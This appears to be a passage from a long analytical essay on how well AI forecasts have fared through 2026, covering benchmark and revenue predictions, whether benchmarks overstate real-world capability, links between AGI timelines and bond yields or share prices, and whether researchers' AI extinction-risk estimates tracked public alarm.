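A survey by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, is a better test. It opened around the end of 2024, when excitement about reasoning models was high, and half of its 421 participants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
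|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
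| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The participants expected faster progress than almost anyone else at the time, but their median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and between 70% and 87% of these ranges did on the benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue.

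They overestimated public concern the most. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament also overestimated how many AI papers researchers would write. Excited people may overestimate how excited or worried others will become, but these two results are not much evidence.

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so the answers also show how forecasters reacted to an exciting model. On FrontierMath, o3 scored 24%, passing the median earlier forecast for the end of 2025 a year early (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*). Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low among participants who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. The excitement therefore made forecasts too optimistic, but it also removed most of their error. Some of the overshoot probably came from relying on the 24% score, which OpenAI had measured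 itself. Epoch AI later measured 18.7%.

### What forecasters missed in 2026

The underestimates grew the following year. In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. These forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

Todd blames part of this on how he extrapolated. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to follow the odds of a correct answer instead of the score. If p is the score, then

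odds = p / (1 − p)

The top FrontierMath score rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to about 40% a year later, which multiplied the odds by about 33. Nine more months at that rate would multiply them by 33^0.75, or about 14, and give a score of about 90%. Adding the same number of points every month would give only 69%. The odds method is also sensitive to the starting score, and gives about 60% if we start from Epoch AI's 18.7% for o3 instead of 2%. An ordinary technical choice can therefore change a forecast by 30 points even if mood has no effect.

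Todd's other reason was that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

LEAP's experts did worse on programming. In late 2025, their median forecast was that AI would score 14% on the hard section of the LiveCodeBench Pro test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, years earlier than forecast. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five of the 15 problems, only two more than earlier models had solved between them.

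Even some of the best forecasters were too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours at 50% success, she predicted that the longest such horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

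Cotra's forecast of 24 hours would have been too low even without any further speedup. At the historical doubling time of 210 days, a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 32 hours in ten months. But the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR can no longer measure horizons of this length reliably. Cotra changed her mind on good evidence, but nobody may ever be able to score her original forecast.

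The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. The question gave as examples the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, on the equations for fluid flow. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

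In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that the panel was divided, with one quarter of the experts at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Spread over 15 years as a constant yearly chance, the median forecast comes to about 6% a year. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. These forecasters were much closer than the survey's 2054, but they would still have been very surprised by a solution in 2026.

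| Who and when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI's solution in September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
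| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

### Why early grading finds underestimates

Todd published his review in October 2026, before many of the forecasts had come due. A test score can pass a forecast early and show that it was too low, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until its date arrives. For example, his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic, but he couldn't yet count it as a miss.

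This problem also affects one of the best-known criticisms of researcher surveys. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 2022 survey in 2023 and found that AI had done nine tasks earlier than the researchers predicted and none later. But the earliest date the researchers had given for any of the 32 tasks was 2024, so no forecast could yet have been shown to be too early.

Eight of the nine tasks happened when the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If all 32 forecasts had been well judged, we would expect about three such surprises at most. The researchers therefore underestimated progress, but by less than the nine-to-nil count suggests. The result was closer to one big surprise than to nine separate ones, because AI had already done at least three of the tasks before the survey and ChatGPT did five more at once.

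The 2025 survey avoids the problem because Epoch AI scored its forecasts after the year ended. Its errors on benchmarks were smaller than those in Todd's review and went in both directions. Its respondents were also unusually bullish, and typical experts would probably have done worse.

### Forecasts that came too early

The best-known forecast of the boom, AI 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, events predicted for January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after 32 months, around the end of 2027. The scenario predicted that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but the company reached that value in October. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified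 by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

The mood explanation predicts that forecasts made during booms will be too optimistic. *AI 2027* came out amid great excitement, and its scenario was too fast, but Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI seems to have been about right so far. The scenario reached AGI in 2027, which its authors thought the most likely year, while his median was already 2028. Counting from April 2025 to the middle of each year, AGI would take 27 months in the scenario and 39 months on his median forecast. His median therefore implied progress at 27/39, or 69%, of the scenario's pace, almost exactly what he and Lifland later measured.

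Later data have also been more favourable to the scenario. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of actual progress to about 75% of the scenario's pace. In September, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, compared with the scenario's figure of $38 billion for the largest AI company. By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's estimates that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

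Company leaders more often predicted progress too early. Todd suggests that advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four failures among five settled predictions. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code that year, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. The site is small and picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than most.

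These leaders have a financial reason to name early dates, while most survey respondents don't. The difference between the two groups is therefore more consistent with incentives distorting public statements than with a general mood affecting all experts. But business leaders' bold forecasts were sometimes right. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

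### Do benchmarks overstate what AI can do?

AI could beat every forecast of its benchmark scores and still be much less useful than those scores suggest. Naam (2026) makes this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance in their own research. He compared the length of task that models completed 80% of the time in that research with the time horizon implied by their benchmark scores. The benchmark time horizon was 33 times as long as the task length at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the task length at Google.

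The gap looks even wider for the best models. By Naam's reconstruction, benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026. That was 133 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google, which would make those horizons about 12 minutes and nine minutes. Naam says the gap arises because benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier.

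If real work always lagged by the same factor, forecasts that relied on benchmarks would need only a modest delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, since

log₂ 33 ≈ 5

and with a doubling every four months AI would make up the difference in about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, AI could keep beating forecasts on benchmarks while AGI remained far away.

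Naam's figures include little or nothing from Anthropic, which has published less detailed data. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence about real work, and it points in the opposite direction from Naam's figures. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic had METR remove from its report what Naam calls the most compelling evidence.

The objection doesn't support the claim that hype inflated the scored forecasts, because those forecasts were of test scores and were too low. It also doesn't apply directly to revenue, which forecasters also underestimated, although some companies may buy AI because their rivals do. Solving open problems in mathematics is real research, but a mathematician can check a proof much as a computer marks a test, so it may be weak evidence about jobs where results are harder to check. Economic output and employment, the broadest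 measures, fit Naam's view best. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on either by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't.

### Other explanations for caution

Forecasters who are slow to revise will underestimate progress whenever it speeds up. Alexander found that over the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median predicted date for a task moved three years later. That is about halfway between leaving the date unchanged and predicting the same number of years from the new survey. Someone who always says "six years" would have been only one year early in 2016 about a task that AI first did in 2023, but five years late when asked again in 2022. The accuracy of the 2016 survey may therefore have been partly luck.

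Caution can also be a reaction to earlier hype. Researchers who remember the failed forecasts of the 1960s, or who don't want to sound like a company head, may choose a later date than the evidence supports. Todd recalls that when he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, many people accused him of falling for company hype. If such accusations make forecasters more cautious, the mood of a boom also pushes their dates later. Comparing the forecasts that the same people give anonymously and in public would show how much of this caution comes from concern for their reputation.

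How well people forecast benchmark scores also doesn't show who is right about AGI. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were not significantly more or less accurate about the next year's scores than people who expected it later.

The boom in which these forecasts were made hasn't ended, either. People who expect a trend to continue look accurate until it stops, so forecasts checked after a slump would be a harder test. Lifland and colleagues give AI a 35% to 65% chance of surpassing top human experts before 2028, a forecast that can be checked in little more than a year. But a single result can't show that a probability near one half was wrong.

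## Do expert forecasts and financial markets move together?

No published study seems to correlate a long series of AGI forecasts with AI share prices. The closest is a study of government bonds, which found that yields fell around releases of AI models when forecasters also moved their dates for AGI earlier. A standard economic argument is that interest rates should rise on such news, so although forecasts and markets may be connected, it is hard to say how.

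### Shares, interest rates and revenue

The price of a share depends on the profits investors expect and on how heavily they discount profits that are years away. Expected AI progress can raise the price, and so can enthusiasm. But faster progress doesn't always make shares more valuable. If a company's dividends grow steadily,

price = next year's dividend / (discount rate − growth rate)

A share with a dividend of $4 is worth $100 if the discount rate is 7% and growth is 3%. Suppose AI raises growth to 5% but also pushes up interest rates, so that the discount rate rises to 10%. The share is now worth $80, despite the faster growth. AI progress can also hurt a company by helping its competitors.

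Long-term interest rates depend on people's expectations for the whole economy over decades. Inflation, wars, government borrowing and central banks affect these rates strongly, while enthusiasm for AI shares affects them less directly.

Revenue is money customers are already paying, so it depends less on investors' hopes, although some companies buy AI only because their rivals have.

### Why expecting AGI should raise interest rates

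Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that financial markets can show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. They relied on real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, and on a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the economy's growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time.

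People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die soon. Less saving leaves less money to lend, so borrowers pay higher interest. Expecting either a good outcome or a catastrophe from AI should therefore raise the real interest rate, r. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, r is 3% in an economy growing at 2% a year. If everyone knew that AI would raise growth to 30%, r would be 31%.

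Investors can't be that certain, so in an online version of the argument Chow and colleagues calculated how much various timelines should add to the 30-year real rate:

| Probability of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 percentage points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 percentage points |
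| 50% by 2027 | 13 percentage points |

The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, below even the 2.8% that the model gave for a world with no chance of transformative AI. The rate had risen by about two percentage points during the year, but Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than AI. They concluded that either AGI was further away than many forecasters believed, or investors were making an enormous mistake.

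Some forecasters have treated market prices as evidence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used interest rates and asset prices to argue that investors didn't expect AGI soon. Forecasts made this way will tend to move with the market for a good reason, but they will also repeat any mistake investors are making.

One reader of the online version thought that traders haven't estimated the probability of transformative AI, in which case prices can't reflect it. Others replied that traders have a large incentive to look for important probabilities they have ignored. But another reader pointed out that trading firms such as Jane Street don't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off. Winning such a bet may also be worth little if the money arrives shortly before AI kills everybody or makes everybody rich.

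The readers also disagreed about how well markets had handled Covid-19, an earlier unfamiliar risk. Share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, weeks after some forum members had started preparing. However, that was about when the data first showed the virus spreading in several countries besides China.

Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly creates new kinds of goods, people may still want to save to buy them later, and interest rates need not rise.

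### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tested whether bond prices respond to AI news. The study first covered model releases from 2023 and 2024. In July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi extended it to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

For each date, they measured how the yields on US government bonds changed from 30 trading days before the release to 30 after it. A yield is the yearly return to someone who buys a bond at today's price and keeps it until it matures. They also tried a window of 15 days on either side. To test whether chance could explain the results, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

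Yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In the shorter window, yields on bonds maturing in five years or more rarely changed this much around random dates. The evidence was weaker in the longer window.

Andrews and Farboodi then compared the yields with the Metaculus forecast for general AI. The median date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13, and yields fell clearly only around the 17. In the shorter window, larger moves toward an earlier date tended to come with larger falls in the yield on ten-year inflation-protected bonds, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between the two changes. In the longer window the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

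This is the best available evidence that forecasters and investors respond to the same events. A general change of mood could also have moved both, but the result held for longer-term bonds after Andrews and Farboodi controlled for the tone of economic news, expected swings in share prices and surprises in economic data. None of these controls measures excitement about AI in particular. More than half of the releases were in 2025, so many of the windows overlap and one unusual month could affect several of them.

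The fall in yields is also a puzzle, because Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields should rise when AGI seems closer. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release reduced expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduced the yearly chance of either catastrophe or extreme abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to a fall of about 1.5 points in growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance. They admit these figures seem surprisingly large and consider other explanations. AI might enrich shareholders while bondholders expect to earn less and therefore save more. Or wealthy shareholders might save most of their gains and put some into bonds.

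A third possibility is that faster growth makes government debt safer. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig support this with official budget estimates in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If productivity growth were a tenth of a percentage point lower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would likewise raise revenue far more than spending, so investors would accept a lower yield. But then the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern.

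*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) casts doubt on the link between yields and timelines. Most of the models in the original study were closed, meaning their developers kept the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) secret. Björkegren added many open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones, so the average effect was close to zero.

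But the Metaculus date shifted in much the same way around both kinds of release. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved the date earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. Bond investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about when AGI will arrive.

Share prices were even less connected to forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting response to the releases in the S&P 500 index of large American companies or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several leading AI developers. This was true whichever way the Metaculus date moved. The result counts against a close link between timelines and AI share prices, although an average over many releases can hide large movements in opposite directions.

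### Nvidia's fall in January 2025

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reported that no company had ever lost so much value in one day. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia had gained nearly $3 trillion over the previous three years, so the fall erased about a fifth of that gain.

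Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* described DeepSeek's model as matching its competitors' performance for an eleventh of the hardware cost. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips. But cheaper AI was a reason to expect AGI sooner, because the same budget would buy more. That week, forecasters who followed the market's mood should have moved their AGI dates later, while those who followed the technical news should have moved them earlier, or left them unchanged if they had already expected such savings.

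Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how the Metaculus forecast changed that week. The cause of any change would be hard to identify anyway, since Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day.

In February, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI one year later, which fits the mood explanation, but he mainly cited an argument about test scores. In April, Lifland moved his date one year earlier. These revisions show no sign of a shared reaction to the crash, though two people can't represent all forecasters.

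Share price moves in 2026 haven't yet provided a better test. The releases Andrews and Farboodi studied end in December 2025, and no one seems to have published a comparison between forecasts and later jumps or falls in AI shares.

### Forecasts that attract money

Investment can also follow forecasts. Harro van Lente and other sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology help bring it about. Once enough people accept a promise, researchers feel obliged to deliver it, funders find it easier to justify paying for it, and competitors fear being left out. A 2006 review of this research by Mads Borup and colleagues treated expectations as descriptions of the future that also attract investment and coordinate people's work.

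A forecast could make itself come true. Suppose AGI would take another $3 trillion of spending, and companies spend $200 billion a year, so it is 15 years away. A famous researcher mistakenly announces that it is eight years away. Investors believe this and double the spending, and AGI arrives after seven and a half years. The forecast was wrong when the researcher made it, but it will look accurate. A later comparison of forecasts and investment might even make it seem that the investment had influenced the forecast.

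Real progress also depends on ideas and skilled people, so doubling the money would probably save less time than this.

Company leaders have the best opportunity to influence investment through forecasts. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and in April the company raised up to $40 billion. But OpenAI's sales were also growing quickly, which gave investors another reason to invest. Founders may also share their forecasts with investors long before publishing them, so the dates of public statements and funding rounds can't show whether the forecast or the investment came first. And leaders don't always predict earlier dates when business is good. According to FutureSearch's record, Amodei lengthened his timeline during 2025, while Anthropic's annualised revenue grew ninefold.

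A boom can also sustain itself without new forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which rising AI share prices enrich wealthy households, which save much of the gain. Their saving lowers interest rates, which supports both high share prices and further investment in AI.

### Revenue as a forecasting input

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has used revenue as one of three measures to forecast when an automated coder will arrive, alongside METR's time horizon and the speedup AI gives programmers. Its forecasters fitted a curve relating the leading AI developer's revenue to AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. They then guessed what the leading company's revenue would be when it first had an automated coder, and calculated when it would reach that level.

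The case for doing this is that customers test AI on their own work and pay for it only if they think it is worth the price. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimated that customers were paying almost $10 billion a month to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The two companies' combined annualised revenue had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year. That total mixes two accounting methods, since Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its share.

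Revenue can also grow when the technology doesn't improve. You and Bye expect that if models stopped getting better tomorrow, sales would almost certainly keep rising for a while as more people adopted them. Growth can come in bursts, too. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, but its revenue only tripled in 2024. You and Bye think the burst that began with coding agents in late 2025 could fade in the same way.

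Some of the spending may also be a product of the boom. A hypothetical calculation shows when this would distort a forecast. Suppose the leading company has annualised revenue of $65 billion, its revenue grows sixfold a year, and it will have an automated coder when revenue reaches $1 trillion. The wait is

log(1,000 / 65) / log 6 ≈ 1.5 years

Suppose a third of the revenue comes from businesses that buy AI only because their rivals do. Leaving out that third delays the date by less than three months, because sales are growing so fast. But if these purchases also explain much of the growth, and genuine demand is only tripling each year, the wait becomes almost three years. Imitative buying therefore delays the date much less when its share of revenue is constant than when that share is growing.

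The AI Futures Project allowed for some of this. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed a rate of five- to sevenfold. They also gave revenue less weight than the speedup for programmers, and acknowledged that revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident in his forecast because all three methods gave nearly the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and general excitement could have influenced all three. The methods also left plenty of room for judgement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the three forecasters' final medians for an automated coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

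Forecasts don't simply follow revenue. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, yet the Metaculus date for general AI moved 28 months further away. Revenue and forecasts did move together in early 2026, when Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in three months and forecasters shortened their timelines. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Opus 4.5, and forecasters cited these agents as a reason for their revisions. A shared technical cause therefore explains the 2026 movement better than the idea that forecasters were following revenue.

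A recession would be a harder test of using revenue to forecast AI progress. Customers might cut their spending while the models kept improving, and a forecast based on revenue would then move later. Part of that delay would be justified, because AI companies use revenue to pay for the computing power that improves their models. The rest would be an error, and forecasters could estimate its size by checking whether test scores and the speedup AI gives programmers were also growing more slowly.

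## Do estimates of AI risk follow public alarm?

AI researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, even though the public became much more worried about AI. In 2026 several prominent researchers warned that AI might kill everyone, and one of these warnings drew 24 million views. Researchers had clearly become more willing to say this in public, but they may not have thought the danger had grown.

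### Forecasts that nobody can score

Mood could affect risk estimates more easily than timelines because risk estimates are harder to check. Someone who predicts an AI's test score finds out within a year or two whether they were right. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be alive to check the forecasts, and if it doesn't, an estimate of 10% may still have been reasonable.

Even a long safe period teaches a forecaster little. Suppose someone can't decide whether AI has a 10% or a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years, and thinks the two figures equally likely to be right. Ten years then pass safely. The probability that the higher figure was right is now

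(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%

A decade without a catastrophe has lowered the estimated risk by only two percentage points. Forecasters can learn more from accidents and from tests of safety methods, but they disagree about what this evidence implies about the risk of extinction.

The subject is also frightening. In Johnson and Tversky's experiment, reading a sad news story raised people's estimates of unrelated dangers. Carlsmith felt shaken by new AI models even when he had expected them. But a lack of feedback can also leave an estimate unchanged. A researcher who settled on 5% years ago may never see a result that forces them to reconsider.

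### Public concern

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, up to 2016. The newspaper published much more about AI after 2009. Its coverage was consistently more hopeful than gloomy, but worries about losing control of AI became more common towards the end of the period.

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, and was still about half in 2025.

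Later polls used different questions, so they can't extend this series. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults in an October 2025 YouGov survey thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that, a year later, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

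YouGov's 53% is the share of people who chose "somewhat likely" or "very likely", while a researcher's 5% is a probability, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. Someone who thinks extinction has a 20% chance might call it somewhat likely.

### What researchers answered in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in its ESPAI surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, before and after public concern rose, so the results can be compared directly. Between the two surveys, many researchers and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for making that risk a global priority.

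Grace and colleagues report these results:

| What researchers gave a probability for | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of HLMI is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
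| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | Not asked | 5% | Not asked | 14.4% |

None of the medians changed. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI had also been 5% in 2016, when press coverage of AI was mostly hopeful. The mean probability of such an outcome fell in 2023, and the share of researchers who gave it at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% to 38%. Researchers also gave less probability to extremely good outcomes, so they seem to have expected less extreme outcomes overall.

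These surveys could have missed a small rise. Only 149 people answered the general question about extinction in 2022, and their answers varied widely, so the true change in the mean could plausibly have been from a fall of about three percentage points to a rise of about four. Still, if public alarm in 2023 had doubled the typical researcher's estimate, the surveys should have shown it.

Bias in who took part is unlikely to have hidden a large rise in the estimates. Worried researchers would probably have been keener to respond in a year of public alarm, which would have pushed the 2023 figures up.

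Between the same surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. If fear had caused that shift, it should have raised the risk estimates at least as much. Researchers may instead have learned about the speed of progress without learning much about its dangers. Or the shorter time to prepare may have raised their risk estimates while governments' new discussions of regulation lowered them by a similar amount.

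### Round numbers and averages

A median can stay the same while many people change their minds, especially if they answer in round numbers, as the researchers probably did. On the general question about extinction, the 25th and 75th percentile answers were 19 percentage points apart in both years, as they would be if they were 1% and 20%.

Suppose 30 out of 100 researchers put the risk at 1%, 40 put it at 5% and 30 put it at 20%. The median is 5% and the mean is 8.3%. After a frightening year, 15 people move from 1% to 5%, and another 15 move from 5% to 20%. Nearly a third of the group has raised its estimate at least fourfold. The mean has risen to about 11%, but the median is still 5%.

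The means in ESPAI did not rise noticeably on any of the repeated questions, so a hidden shift of this size is unlikely. But the mean depends mostly on the most worried people, so it can also miss a shift. If all 30 researchers who said 1% moved to 2%, the mean would rise by only 0.3 points, even though each of them would now think extinction twice as likely.

### The wording matters more than the year

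Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about extinction from AI in general gave 5%, even though the 5% should include the risk from losing control. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the same gap appeared in both years. Naming a cause may make a catastrophe easier to imagine. The wording of the question changed the median more than a year of public alarm, which left it unchanged.

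Wording can matter far more among the general public. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's wording, enough to turn 5% into roughly one in 20 million. Their estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events and their odds. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might be less affected.

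Some researchers object to the survey questions about extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If many sceptics refused for the same reason, the published estimates are too high. But few of those who took part skipped these questions. Grace and colleagues gave every participant a question about the long-run effect of HLMI, which 97% answered, and one of the extinction questions, which 95% answered.

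Researchers give a different impression when asked an open question. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Existential threats were not their main concern. The two findings are compatible, because someone can put extinction at 5% when asked and still worry more about misinformation. In the 2023 ESPAI, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

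Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%. These people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they answered a slightly different question more than two years after the researchers did, so the result is weak evidence of a change in opinion. But a journalist who compared their 50% with the researchers' 5% could write an alarming story about a tenfold rise.

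### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether argument could change risk estimates. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and debating. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

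At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Few participants had changed their minds much. Superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts on most questions, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

The groups mostly agreed that AGI was coming. Superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI existed, and AI experts gave 87%, though only five of them answered. If extinction from AI requires AGI, we can divide each group's extinction estimate by its estimate for AGI:

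0.38 / 75 ≈ 0.5%

3 / 87 ≈ 3.4%

These are rough figures for the chance of extinction by 2100 once AGI exists. The experts' figure is still about seven times the superforecasters', so timelines explain very little of the disagreement. The two groups must have disagreed mainly about how dangerous AGI would be, and there was hardly any direct evidence about that in 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in the spring of 2023, when public alarm was growing quickly. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and about 0.1% among the sceptics. The two groups had moved little closer together, despite the discussion and the news.

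This is evidence against mood as the main influence on risk estimates, since mood should have moved both groups in the same direction. Technical evidence does not seem to be the main influence either, since these people discussed the same facts for weeks and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100. The estimates seem to depend mostly on general beliefs they already held, such as how often predictions of disaster come true and how well society copes with new dangers.

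### The warnings of September 2026

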